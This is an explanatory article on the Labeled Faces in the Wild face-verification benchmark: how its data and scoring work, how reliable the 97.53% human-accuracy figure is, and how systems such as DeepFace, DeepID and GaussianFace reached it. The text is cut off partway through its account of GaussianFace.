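# Labeled Faces in the Wild, YouTube Faces and the claim of human-level face recognition

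## What does Labeled Faces in the Wild ask, and how is it scored?

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a public collection of news photographs of faces, labeled with the names of the people shown. Computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst released it in 2007 as a test for face recognition software. YouTube Faces (YTF), which followed in 2011, uses video clips instead. In both tests, the software's only task is to decide whether two photographs, or two clips, show the same person, and it repeats this for thousands of pairs. In 2014 and 2015, several systems scored close to, and then above, a 2009 figure for human accuracy on LFW, and their makers reported human-level performance or better.

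### Verification and identification

The term "face recognition" covers several tasks. In face verification, a system decides whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In face identification, it searches a gallery, a stored collection of known faces, for the person in a new image, as when looking for an unknown suspect in a file of mugshots. *Labeled Faces in the Wild: A Survey* (Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes closed-set identification, where the person is certain to be in the gallery, from open-set identification, where the person may not be.

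LFW tests verification, though the terminology in older papers can be confusing. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007) called the task "pair matching" in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* and used "face verification" for gallery search. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) switched to the more common usage in *Labeled Faces in the Wild: Updates and New Reporting Procedures* after comments from other researchers.

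Learned-Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of task made face recognition in real-world settings much easier, enough to attract a wide range of research groups. The choice also limits what can be inferred from a score. On the project's web page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, the curators warn that it is very difficult to predict from a verification score how well a system will search a gallery.

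### From two photographs to one answer

Many recent systems first turn each face image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system that reduces a face to 128 numbers, scaled so that their squares sum to 1.

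Suppose an embedding has two numbers instead of 128. Photograph A gives (0.6, 0.8), photograph B gives (0.8, 0.6) and photograph C gives (0.8, −0.6). A common measure of similarity multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. The similarity of A and B is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and that of A and C is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The system labels a pair "same person" if its similarity is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels A and B "same person" and A and C "different people". Schroff and colleagues use squared distance, which is smaller when embeddings are more alike. For embeddings of length 1, the two measures are equivalent because squared distance equals 2 minus twice the similarity. The threshold they used for most of LFW, a squared distance of 1.242, corresponds to a similarity of about 0.38.

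A system can go wrong by calling two different people the same, or by failing to recognise one person in two photographs. The false match rate is the share of mismatched pairs (two different people) that it wrongly calls the same person. The true match rate is the share of matched pairs (one person twice) that it correctly calls the same person. Take ten invented pairs. The five matched pairs have similarities of 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.55 and 0.38, and the five mismatched pairs have 0.61, 0.42, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.05. Three possible thresholds give these results:

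| Threshold | True match rate | False match rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 40% | 80% |

Accuracy, the share of all pairs answered correctly, is 80% in every row, but the errors differ. At a threshold of 0.70 the system accepts no mismatched pairs but misses two in five matched pairs. At 0.35 it finds every matched pair but accepts two in five mismatched pairs. Someone guarding a door would probably want the higher threshold, to keep strangers out, while someone sorting holiday pictures might prefer the lower one, to avoid missing any matches.

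A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true match rate against the false match rate at every threshold. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, drew theirs by saving the system's output for each test pair and then moving a threshold across all the values. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen matched pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched pair. In the invented example, the matched pair scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.88. Huang and colleagues recognized that such curves are useful and suggested that systems output a probability, so that a user could weigh one type of error against the other. But they asked researchers to report at least accuracy, and the claims of human-level performance are based on that measure.

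### How the database came together

The photographs come from a Berkeley project, described in *Names and Faces in the News* (Berg, Berg and colleagues, 2004). The team collected about half a million captioned pictures from Yahoo News over roughly two years and used a face detector to extract 44,773 large, clear faces. They wanted software to work out from the captions which name belonged to which face. They also found that published accuracy figures did not match experience of face recognition in actual use, which suggested to them that the laboratory photographs in existing test sets lacked something important. The news pictures had coloured light, spectacles, moustaches, occasional wigs and all sorts of expressions. The team used the phrase "in the wild" for faces photographed under such conditions.

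Other researchers soon began using the collection, informally called "Faces in the Wild", although it was poorly suited to testing. Software had assigned the names, and Huang and colleagues estimated that 77% of them were correct. The same picture often appeared several times. Each group therefore made its own subset, which made results hard to compare, and the Amherst team decided that it was worth preparing a proper test set.

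The LFW team went back to the raw pictures and ran the Viola-Jones detector, a standard program for finding faces. An operator removed any detections that were not faces. The team then named each face by hand, using general knowledge or the caption, and dropped any they could not identify. They also removed duplicates, which they defined as images made from the same original photograph, even after recropping, rescaling or compression. Two pictures of a celebrity that different photographers took at nearly the same moment both stayed in. Finally, the team enlarged the detector's box by a factor of 2.2 in each dimension to include more of the head, and scaled the result to 250 by 250 pixels. An LFW image therefore shows hair and some background as well as a face, which matters for the human scores.

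Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 4,069 have one image and 1,680 have two or more. Five people account for 1,140 of the images, and George W. Bush alone has 530, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's guide to the files, *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW)*. A few names are still wrong, and the curators list them on the home page.

Filtering the images with the Viola-Jones detector skewed LFW towards frontal faces, because the detector tends to miss faces that look away from the camera. *Names and Faces*, a longer account of the Berkeley collection by Berg, Berg and colleagues, describes this as a general weakness of the detectors of the time. Learned-Miller and colleagues report that most LFW faces are within 20 degrees of frontal, and they acknowledge that this makes pose easier to deal with than in databases where heads turn further.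 The Amherst team had good reason to use the filter, because a recognition method that worked on the detector's output could be combined with the detector into a complete system, without anyone having to align the faces by hand.

Still, the database is less varied than "in the wild" suggests. The photographs vary widely in expression, clothing, setting and camera, but much less in the angle of the head, and few show a face in very poor light. According to the *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* page, the database also has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and a relatively small proportion of women, and many ethnic groups have little or no representation.

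### Drawing the pairs

The way Huang and colleagues drew pairs for the verification test strongly affects its difficulty. To make a matched pair, they picked a person at random from those with at least two images, then picked two of that person's images at random. On any one draw, Bush was therefore no more likely to be picked than someone with two photographs. Over the whole test, however, people with more images supply more pairs. The main test has 3,000 matched pairs, but only 1,680 people can supply any, and a person with two images can supply only one because the procedure discards repeats. The remaining pairs must come from people whom news photographers pictured more often.

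For a mismatched pair, the team picked two people at random, without looking for lookalikes, and took one image of each. Many mismatched pairs therefore show people who differ clearly in sex, age or colouring. If women made up a quarter of a set, 37.5% of its mismatched pairs (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) would join a man and a woman. A system can reject such a pair without detecting anything particular to either person. The developers of a later variant of the test, quoted on the home page, judged almost all of LFW's mismatched pairs quite easy to tell apart.

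### The two Views and their rules

Huang and colleagues organised the pairs into two groups, called Views. View 1 is for development. It has 2,200 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, half of them matched, and researchers may use it as often as they like to try out designs and settings. View 2 is for the published score. It has 6,000 pairs in ten folds, each with 300 matched and 300 mismatched pairs, and ideally a research team would use it only once, when the method is final.

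Scoring on View 2 takes ten rounds. In each round, the system trains from scratch on nine folds and then classifies the pairs in the tenth. The threshold must be chosen using the training folds or View 1, never the test fold. For FaceNet, Schroff and colleagues chose it on the nine training folds and got 1.242 in every round except the eighth, where it was 1.256.

No person in a test fold may appear in the training folds. The team made sure of this by assigning people to folds first and drawing pairs within each fold afterwards. A system therefore cannot study a test person in advance. It has to learn how photographs of one person tend to differ and how photographs of two people tend to differ, and apply that to strangers. (Training on faces from outside LFW, which the 2007 rules did not foresee, later complicated this.)

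The University of Massachusetts Amherst guide also requires the system to judge each test pair without using information from any other test pair. Otherwise, if one photograph were paired with photographs of five different people, a program could compare all five pairs, accept the likeliest match and reject the other four, because at most one can be correct.

Anyone can download the correct answers to View 2. The organisers of an earlier evaluation, the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, had argued for keeping test sets secret, because a researcher who can see the test results may pick, knowingly or not, settings that happen to suit those particular pairs. The score will then overstate how well the method would do on new pairs. Huang and colleagues at Amherst fully agreed but published the answers anyway, for "practical reasons" that they did not explain. They hoped that clear instructions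 would keep the problem small and thought that the size and difficulty of the data might help.

Nothing enforces those instructions. Even if every research group had run View 2 only once, the field as a whole would still have run it many times. Learned-Miller and colleagues count more than 50 papers that improved on the benchmark in some respect, and each new group could see which ideas had done well on the same 6,000 pairs.

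A smaller leak exists between the Views themselves, because the team drew both from the same photographs to make each as large as possible. Some View 1 images therefore reappear in View 2, and a program that stored every View 1 training pair could look up some of the View 2 answers. Huang and colleagues raised this possibility but expected the bias to be very small in most cases. They pointed out that nobody would arrive at such a program through honest development, because memorising those pairs would not improve results on View 1's own test pairs, which show other people.

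### Accuracy and its standard error

Let $p_i$ be the percentage of the 600 pairs in fold $i$ that the system answers correctly. The estimated mean accuracy is the plain average of the ten folds:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i$$

The standard error of the mean, which Huang and colleagues also require, comes from the scatter of the folds around that average:

$$SE = \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{10}}, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i - \hat{\mu})^2}{9}}$$

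The standard error estimates how far the average would typically move if one repeated the test with new folds of the same kind. Suppose a system scores 85, 87, 84, 86, 88, 83, 85, 86, 84 and 82 percent on the ten folds. The mean accuracy is 85.0%. The differences from the mean are 0, 2, −1, 1, 3, −2, 0, 1, −1 and −3, and their squares add up to 30. So $\hat{\sigma}$ is the square root of 30/9, or 1.83, and the standard error is 1.83 divided by the square root of 10, or 0.58. A paper would report 85.0% ± 0.58%.

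Any two of the ten training sets share eight folds, so the ten rounds are not fully independent. Huang and colleagues note that the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the standard error.

### Machine scores up to 2009

Half the pairs are matched, so guessing scores 50%. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) published the first baselines in a workshop paper also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. Eigenfaces, a 1991 method that finds the main directions in which face images vary and compares faces by their positions along them, scored 60.02% ± 0.79%. The strongest system the team knew of, by Nowak and Jurie, scored 72.45% ± 0.40%. It scored 73.33% ± 0.60% on images first aligned by software, but the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

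The same paper included an identification task with LFW images of 120 people. Eigenfaces identified the person correctly 12.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance, and was never right for half of the 120. Huang and colleagues described Nowak and Jurie's result on pairs as "far below human-level performance", although nobody had yet published a measurement of human performance on LFW.

A year later Kumar and colleagues, at Columbia University, reached 85.29%. Many of the mistakes they found in earlier systems seemed avoidable, such as mistaking a man for a woman or a young person for an old one. Their system scored each face on 65 traits that people can describe in words, such as sex, age and hair colour. It also scored how closely parts of the face, such as the eyes or mouth, resembled those of 60 reference people, and then compared the two faces' scores. The traits alone gave 83.62%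 and the resemblances alone 84.14%. Combining them cut the previous best system's error rate by 31.68%, which means that system's accuracy was about 78.5%.

Kumar and colleagues reported their 85.29% with a margin of ± 1.23%, which they describe as a standard deviation across folds; if so, the standard error is about 0.39. Their face detector failed on 53 of the 6,000 pairs, and they assumed average performance on these. The LFW rules count a missing answer as wrong, so Learned-Miller and colleagues lower the score to 84.52%. By either figure, one of the best systems of 2009 got around 900 pairs wrong. Six years later, FaceNet scored 99.63%. For the same 2009 paper, Kumar and colleagues also had ten people judge each pair through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that matches online workers to online jobs.

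## Where does the human score of 97.53% come from?

The figure comes from one of three tests that Kumar and colleagues ran on the 6,000 pairs of View 2. They wanted to know how well people do on LFW and what makes its photographs easy or hard to match. They borrowed their procedure from a 2007 study by Alice O'Toole and colleagues, which compared people with face recognition software, and moved it to Mechanical Turk. Workers rated how confident they were that a pair of images showed the same person or different people. Ten workers rated each pair, and Kumar and colleagues averaged the ratings. Unlike the software, the workers saw no training examples.

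The tests differed only in which parts of each image the workers could see. One used the original LFW images. Another used tight crops, which blacked out most of the image and left the eyes, nose and mouth, sometimes with a little hair, ear or neck. The last used inverse crops, which hid only the face.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy | Pairs wrong, out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 99.20% | about 48 |
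| Tight crop | 97.53% | about 148 |
| Inverse crop | 94.27% | about 344 |

Kumar and colleagues report a total of 240,000 answers, but ten ratings for each of 6,000 pairs make 60,000 answers per test, or 180,000 for three tests. Their total would fit four tests, so they may have run another one and left it out, or they may have made a mistake. Each of the three accuracies is based on its own 60,000 answers, so the discrepancy need not affect them.

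### What the workers could tell without a face

The inverse-crop result surprised Kumar and colleagues. People who could not see the face did better than the researchers' own software, which used only the face. That software had scored 85.29% and was one of the best programs of the year.

An inverse crop still contains hair, clothing and a fair amount of background. Kumar and colleagues mention the occasion (a sports shot, an interview, a press conference) as a possible clue, and note that some people had the same background in more than one picture. LFW includes pictures that two photographers took at nearly the same moment, so a matched pair can show the same jacket in front of the same curtain. These clues can also help with mismatched pairs. A player in a team shirt and a minister at a lectern are probably different people, and hair and clothes often reveal a person's sex.

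Clues like these would be of little use at a passport desk. Kumar and colleagues concluded that face verification software should ignore everything outside the face, because the background could raise its LFW score without improving its accuracy on real data.

People misjudged 148 pairs when they saw tight crops and 48 when the hair and background were restored, a drop of about two-thirds. The 99.20% score therefore partly reflects what news photographs show around the face. For software that is given only the face, 97.53% is the closer comparison, though the workers could still see some hair and ears in some crops.

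### Pooling ten answers

All three figures are pooled human scores. An accuracy of 97.53% means that the average of ten workers' ratings was wrong for about 148 pairs. It does not measure how often individual workers were wrong.

Suppose workers rate a pair from −2 (surely different) to +2 (surely the same), and any average above zero counts as "same". (The scale is invented, as Kumar and colleagues do not describe theirs.) For one matched pair, seven workers answer +1 and three answer −1. The average is +0.4, so the pair counts as correct and the three wrong answers do not lower the score. For another matched pair, four workers answer +2 and six wrongly answer −1. The average is +0.2, so this pair also counts as correct, although most of the workers got it wrong.

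A simple majority vote shows how large the effect can be. Let each of ten raters be right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let a coin toss settle any five-five tie. The group is then right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{10}{5} p^5 (1-p)^5$$

The sum covers the cases where six or more raters are right, and the last term adds half of the ties.

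| Each rater's accuracy | One rater's errors in 6,000 pairs | Group accuracy | Group's errors in 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 90.1% | about 593 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 98.0% | about 117 |
| 90% | 600 | 99.9% | about 5 |

By this formula, ten independent raters who were each right only 79% of the time would score about 97.5% as a group.

The workers of 2009 were probably better than that, because real raters do not err independently. Some pairs fool nearly everyone. Pooling answers removes mistakes particular to one rater, such as a slip of attention, but not mistakes that most raters share. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are lookalikes and unflattering snapshots. Each rater's overall accuracy is again 80%. A vote of ten now gets almost all the ordinary pairs right and almost all the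 hard ones wrong, so the group scores 80.4%, hardly better than one person.

How much pooling raised the 2009 score therefore depends on how much the workers' errors overlapped. Kumar and colleagues did not publish the data needed to work that out, but psychologists have measured individual scores and the gains from pooling on other tests.

### What one person scores

The usual reference is the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Burton, White and McNeill (2010) built from photographs of 304 volunteers. It has 168 pairs, half of them matched. The two photographs in a matched pair show the same person from the front with a neutral expression, and were taken about 15 minutes apart with different cameras. For the mismatched pairs, the team used sorting by similarity to find the face in the collection that looked most like each target. They removed clothing and background but left the hair to avoid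 making the task artificially hard.

Three hundred people aged 18 to 80 took the test with no time limit. They averaged 89.9%, with individual scores from 62% to 100%. Half of them made at least 13 mistakes, and the lowest-scoring quarter made at least 24. Burton and colleagues then made a short version from the 40 pairs that caused the most errors and gave it to 194 new people. The mean fell to 81.3%. Scores ranged from 51% to 100%, and the lowest was about what guessing would give.

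More recent results are similar. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) puts average accuracy between 60% and 90% on many tests with unfamiliar faces. In its own experiment, 113 participants recruited online averaged 81.8% at the first attempt on an 80-pair test, with individual scores from 57.5% to 98.8%. The test was the short form of a successor to the Glasgow test. *GFMT2* (White, Guilbert and Varela, 2022) describes this successor, which is harder because the faces vary in pose, expression and distance from the camera.

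None of these averages can replace the missing LFW figure. The Glasgow mismatched pairs are lookalikes, while LFW's are random and usually much easier to reject. But LFW's matched pairs can differ in lighting, expression and age in ways that the original Glasgow pairs do not. The size of the differences between people does carry over. Two adults with normal lives and normal eyesight can be 30 points apart on the same set of pairs, which a single number for "human accuracy" doesn't show.

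### Measured gains from pooling

White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, reanalysed the answers of the 300 people who had taken the full Glasgow test. They used a computer to draw random groups and took the majority answer in each group. Groups of two did worse than single people, because the rule counted every tie as "same". Groups of four did better. Groups of 32 reached 99.2% and groups of 64 reached 99.5%, a score that only two of the 300 had beaten alone.

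The gain also appeared in groups without high scorers. White and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 47 people who had scored below 83%. Groups of eight or more averaged 85.4%, while the best of the 47 scored 82.1% alone.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the 2009 procedure. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers rated the 40 pairs of the short Glasgow test on a seven-point scale. Half of the workers rated how similar the two images looked, and the other half rated how likely they were to show the same person. White and colleagues averaged the ratings over random groups of different sizes and measured how well the averages separated matched from mismatched pairs, using the AUC:

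| Raters averaged | AUC, rating similarity | AUC, rating "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.809 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.843 | 0.941 |
| 8 | 0.892 | 0.971 |
| 29 | 0.917 | 0.985 |

Kumar and colleagues asked about identity, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Eight raters together had an AUC of 0.971, but individually they averaged 0.809. We can't infer from this what the 2009 workers would have scored alone, because AUC measures something different from accuracy and the pairs were harder than most of LFW's. Still, the table shows that a group can score in the high nineties when its members' individual scores are ordinary.

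The gain from adding raters levels off. In an earlier web experiment with similarity ratings, White and colleagues found little improvement beyond about ten raters, when accuracy was still well short of perfect. The raters made the same mistakes, consistently rating some pairs of photos of different people as more alike than some pairs of the same person. White and colleagues expect this on any test with unfamiliar faces because two photos of the same person can differ more than photos of two different people, as Rob Jenkins and others argued in 2011.

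Carragher and Hancock measured smaller groups. A single person averaged 81.8% at the first attempt, two people together 84.9%, and three 88.5%. Three independent raters of that ability would reach about 91% by majority vote, so the overlap in their errors lowered the score by a few points. Two people's ratings of the same pairs had a correlation of about 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement in pattern. Some of that agreement reflects both people being right, but the ratings are far from the independence that the formula assumes.

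The method of combining answers probably mattered little in 2009. Kramer and Javorková (2024), in *Face matching as a majority*, compared several methods on three tests of unfamiliar face matching and found that a plain majority vote did best. Taking people's average confidence into account did not improve on it.

### Familiar faces

Many of the people in LFW are celebrities. Learned-Miller and colleagues, who include the curators of LFW, wrote in their survey that human judges therefore had an "unfair advantage". A worker might have seen dozens of earlier pictures of a politician or an actor. Giving software the equivalent experience would break the LFW rules. They add that researchers have nevertheless widely cited the human results as a target.

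The advantage can be large, because people match faces they know much better than faces they don't. Burton and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that people typically get 10% to 25% of unfamiliar pairs wrong, depending on the images, but score at or near the maximum on familiar ones. They also describe experiments by Clutterbuck and Johnston in which matching improved steadily as viewers had more exposure to a person. Viewers seem to learn how a particular face changes from picture to picture, which they can't learn from a single photograph of a stranger.

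*Viewers base estimates of face matching accuracy on their own familiarity* (Ritchie, Smith and Jenkins, 2015) reports the same advantage in four experiments, three with celebrities and one with people the participants knew personally. Participants also expected other viewers to do better on faces that the participants themselves knew. This may partly explain why near-perfect human scores on LFW caused so little surprise. The pairs look easy to a researcher who recognises most of the faces, and it takes some effort to imagine them as pictures of strangers.

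In LFW, familiarity probably helps most with matched pairs, which tend to show the people the press pictured most. Mismatched pairs include many people who appear in the database only once and are presumably less famous. Recognising one of the two faces in a mismatched pair is still often enough, since a worker who knows what a president looks like can usually see that the other man is someone else.

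Nobody can subtract this effect from the score, because Kumar and colleagues do not report asking the workers whom they recognised. As a hypothetical example, if the workers knew someone in half of the pairs and the group got all of those right, the 148 errors would all fall among the other 3,000 pairs, and the pooled score on unfamiliar faces would be 95.1%.

The workers' country may also have affected the score. In *Unconstrained face recognition*, Best-Rowden, Bisht and colleagues (2014) had Mechanical Turk workers judge YouTube Faces. Workers in the United States were more accurate than those in India, possibly because they knew more of the public figures. Kumar and colleagues do not report where their workers lived.

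### Is the figure too high or too low?

Pooling and familiarity both raise the 97.53% above what one person would score on strangers' faces. Other features of the experiment lower the score.

Workers who are paid by the task have a reason to hurry. In the web experiment with similarity ratings, White and colleagues included three trials that showed the same image twice, which anyone paying attention should have given the top rating. They excluded the 25 of 87 volunteers who failed this check. The experiment with 60 workers began with 69, before they excluded four who failed the same check and five others who did no better than chance. Carragher and Hancock, who used a different recruitment site, excluded only one of 125 participants for failing an attention check. Carelessness evidently varies a lot between online samples.

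Pooling also protects the score against careless workers. Suppose seven out of ten raters are right 90% of the time and the other three click at random. If their errors are independent, a majority vote still gets 98.3% of the pairs right, compared with 99.9% when all ten pay attention, but average individual accuracy drops from 90% to 78%. Inattention on Mechanical Turk could therefore have greatly lowered the unpublished individual scores while taking only a point or two off the published one.

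The workers in 2009 were given no training examples, but a few at the start would probably not have changed the result much, since practice alone seems to help people little. Carragher and Hancock's participants took the same test three times in one session and scored 81.8%, 81.0% and 80.8%. They became readier to answer "same", so accuracy on matched pairs rose from 85.0% to 92.2% while accuracy on mismatched pairs fell from 78.7% to 69.5%. According to Carragher and Hancock, training courses that last hours or days bring gains of around 6% at best, and sometimes none. Feedback on LFW's own pairs, however, might have taught the workers something about the test.

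The images were also tightly cropped, which removed hair and other features that people normally use. This probably makes 97.53% too low as a measure of everyday human ability, but it is a fair score to compare with software that is given only the face. The higher score on full images is not a good replacement, because it depends too much on backgrounds and clothing.

The 97.53% figure is probably higher than an ordinary person, working alone, would score on tight crops of strangers' faces. Pooling people's answers has a large measured effect, and familiarity with the faces adds to it. Little pushes the figure the other way, since the comparison is also with tight crops, practice appears to matter little, and pooling absorbs most of the harm from careless raters. The figure is not a ceiling on human ability, however. Some people get every pair right on the Glasgow test, and forensic examiners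 and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, do better than most.

Kumar and colleagues could have settled much of this with the data they collected, but they report only the three accuracies and their ROC curves. They do not give individual scores or show how much accuracy varied between workers or across the ten folds, though they do report the variation across folds for the software. They also do not say how many workers took part, how many pairs each one rated, or how they set the threshold that turned average ratings into "same" or "different". If they chose the best point on the curve afterwards, that would have raised the score slightly.

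They also report no attention checks for the matching tests, which is a little surprising because they were careful about quality elsewhere in the same project. To train their software, they paid Mechanical Turk workers to label the traits of faces, showed them some labeled examples, gave every job to three workers and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For the matching tests, the only safeguard they describe is averaging ten answers, and the published result includes only that average, not the individual workers' answers.

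## Which systems reached and passed the human score on LFW, and how did they work?

By April 2014, Facebook's DeepFace had nearly matched the Mechanical Turk workers' score on tightly cropped photographs. It got about 159 of LFW's 6,000 pairs wrong, compared with about 148 for the workers. GaussianFace, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, passed that score the same month with about 89 errors. In December, DeepID2+, from the same university, also passed the workers' score on the original, uncropped photographs. Apart from GaussianFace, these systems and their best-known successors are neural networks that learned from hundreds of thousands or millions of faces outside LFW. They differ mostly in what their makers trained them to do.

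### How DeepFace processes a photograph

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) focuses on turning every face to the front and training a very large network on the results. Turning the faces first makes the training easier, because the eyes and mouth are then in the same place in every image.

DeepFace starts with the part of the photograph where a detector has found a face. A landmark program marks six points at the centres of the eyes, at the tip of the nose and along the mouth. The system then shifts, rotates and scales the image to bring these points close to fixed positions, and repeats the process until the image stops changing much. This two-dimensional alignment straightens a tilted head, but it can't correct for a head turned to one side.

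To do that, DeepFace needs a rough idea of the face's shape in three dimensions. A second program marks 67 points on the straightened image. Taigman and colleagues had already marked the same 67 points by hand on a generic 3D face, the average of a set of scans. DeepFace looks for the camera angle from which the generic face's points would land closest to those in the photograph. Let $x$ be the positions of the 67 points in the photograph, $X$ the matching points on the 3D face (arranged as a matrix) and $P$ the eight numbers that describe the camera. DeepFace chooses $P$ to minimise

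$$r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r, \qquad r = x - XP$$

The residual $r$ is the mismatch left after the best fit. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how unreliable each point is, so points on the face's outline, which are hard to locate, count for less.

DeepFace then cuts the face into triangles with landmarks at their corners and stretches each triangle to its position in a frontal view. On its own, this would give everyone the proportions of the generic face and erase some of the differences the system needs. Taigman and colleagues therefore add the residuals back to the target positions, so that a wide jaw, for example, stays wide. They call the whole step frontalization.

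The frontal colour image, 152 by 152 pixels, goes into a network that Taigman and colleagues describe as having nine layers, though they name only eight; the ninth may be the final conversion to probabilities. The first three layers pick up simple features such as edges and texture. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, but each of the next three layers in DeepFace uses different filters at every location. This makes sense because, after alignment, the area between the eyes and the eyebrows is always in the same place and looks very different from the area between the nose and the mouth. The last two layers combine information from the whole face.

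Separate filters for every location give the network more than 120 million adjustable numbers, and setting them requires a lot of data. Taigman and colleagues used 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 of each person.

They trained the network to name the person in each photograph. The last layer produces one output $o_k$ for each of the 4,030 people, and the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is small when the correct person $k$ has a high probability:

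$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_h e^{o_h}}, \qquad L = -\log p_k$$

Suppose there are only three people, with outputs of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The first person's probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first output to 4, the probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. Training DeepFace this way took three days and about 15 passes through the photographs.

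The names are useless on LFW because it shows different people, so DeepFace drops the last layer and uses the 4,096 numbers from the layer before it as the embedding. It divides each number by the largest value that number reached in the training photographs, scales the whole embedding to length 1, and compares two faces using the sum of products introduced earlier.

### Where DeepFace's accuracy came from

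One network scored 95.92% with that simple comparison and no training on LFW. Accuracy depended heavily on the alignment. A network trained on faces with only the two-dimensional alignment scored 94.3%. With no alignment, only a crop around the detected face, accuracy was 87.9%, partly because some of the face could fall outside the crop. Alignment alone was not enough, since frontalized faces scored 91.4% when older, hand-designed features replaced the network.

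Taigman and colleagues then raised the score in four steps:

| Version of DeepFace | LFW accuracy | Pairs wrong, out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, simple comparison | 95.92% | about 245 |
| Same network, comparison learned from LFW pairs | 97.00% | 180 |
| Three networks with different inputs | 97.15% | 171 |
| The same three and a network trained on pairs | 97.25% | 165 |
| The same four and four more copies of the first network | 97.35% | 159 |

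The largest gain came from learning how to compare two embeddings, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The learned comparison starts from the terms of a weighted chi-square distance:

$$\chi^2(f_1, f_2) = \sum_i w_i \frac{(f_1[i] - f_2[i])^2}{f_1[i] + f_2[i]}$$

The weights $w_i$ let some of the 4,096 numbers count for more than others. Dividing by the sum of the two numbers makes a given difference count for more when both are small. Training a classifier on LFW's own pairs, following the ten-fold procedure, set the weights and removed about 65 errors.

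The other seven networks together removed only 21 more errors. Two used different versions of the image, one aligned in two dimensions and one in greyscale with edge information. Another was a Siamese network, in which two identical copies process the two photographs and a final unit uses the differences to predict whether they show the same person. When Taigman and colleagues tried to train it on LFW, it fitted those photographs too closely, because about 9,000 images were far too few for 120 million adjustable numbers. They had to collect about 3 million more photographs, 30 each of 100,000 new people.

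More training data and more layers reduced errors on Facebook's own photographs. The full network misnamed 8.7% of the faces held back for testing. Training on only a tenth of the photographs raised the error rate to 20.7%, and removing three layers raised it to 13.5%. Taigman and colleagues concluded that even 4.4 million photographs were not enough to reach the network's limit.

### DeepID and the layer before the names

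Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes*, reached 97.45% with about a twentieth as many photographs. Their system, DeepID, learned from 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, none of whom appear in LFW. It used no 3D model and cut 100 overlapping patches from each roughly aligned face. Some patches covered the whole face, and others only the area around an eye, the nose or a corner of the mouth. A separate small network handled each patch.

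Each network was trained to identify people with a softmax output layer, as DeepFace was. The layer before that output gave 160 numbers for the original image and another 160 for its mirror image. Together the networks produced 32,000 numbers per face, which a standard statistical method reduced to 150.

DeepID compares two embeddings with a method called Joint Bayesian. The method treats an embedding $x$ as the sum of two parts: $\mu$, which is the same in every photograph of a person, and $\varepsilon$, which varies with the pose, the light and the expression. From the training faces it estimates how much each part tends to vary. It then asks how probable the two embeddings are if they share one $\mu$, compared with how probable they are if each has its own:

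$$r(x_1, x_2) = \log \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{same person})}{P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{different people})}$$

Differences lower $r$ only slightly if they are common between photographs of one person, and much more if they are rare. This method scored 97.20%, and adapting the comparison to LFW's training folds raised the score to 97.45%.

Sun and colleagues also tested why the layer before the output makes a good embedding. In an earlier version of DeepID, trained on 4,349 people, they used the 4,349 output probabilities as the embedding and got only about 66% on LFW. These probabilities describe a stranger by resemblance to particular celebrities, and Sun and colleagues found them erratic. The layer before has only 160 numbers to distinguish 4,349 people, so there can't be one number for each person. The numbers have to represent features that many faces share to different degrees, and these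 features are also useful for describing strangers.

If that explanation is right, training on more people to name should improve the embedding. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of people in the training set from 136 to 4,349, accuracy with a single patch rose by about 10 percentage points, or about 2 points per doubling.

### GaussianFace, which is not a deep network

The first system to pass 97.53% worked quite differently. Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that judges a new case by its similarity to known ones. It has no stack of layers. Here each case is a pair of photographs, and a function called a kernel measures how similar two cases are. The central estimate for a new pair is

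$$\bar{f}_* = K_* K^{-1} \hat{f}$$

$K_*$ lists the similarities between the new pair and each training pair, and $K$ lists the similarities among the training pairs. $\hat{f}$ contains the scores fitted to the training pairs, which are high for matched pairs and low for mismatched ones. A new pair therefore gets a high score if it resembles matched training pairs. Another function converts the score into a probability.

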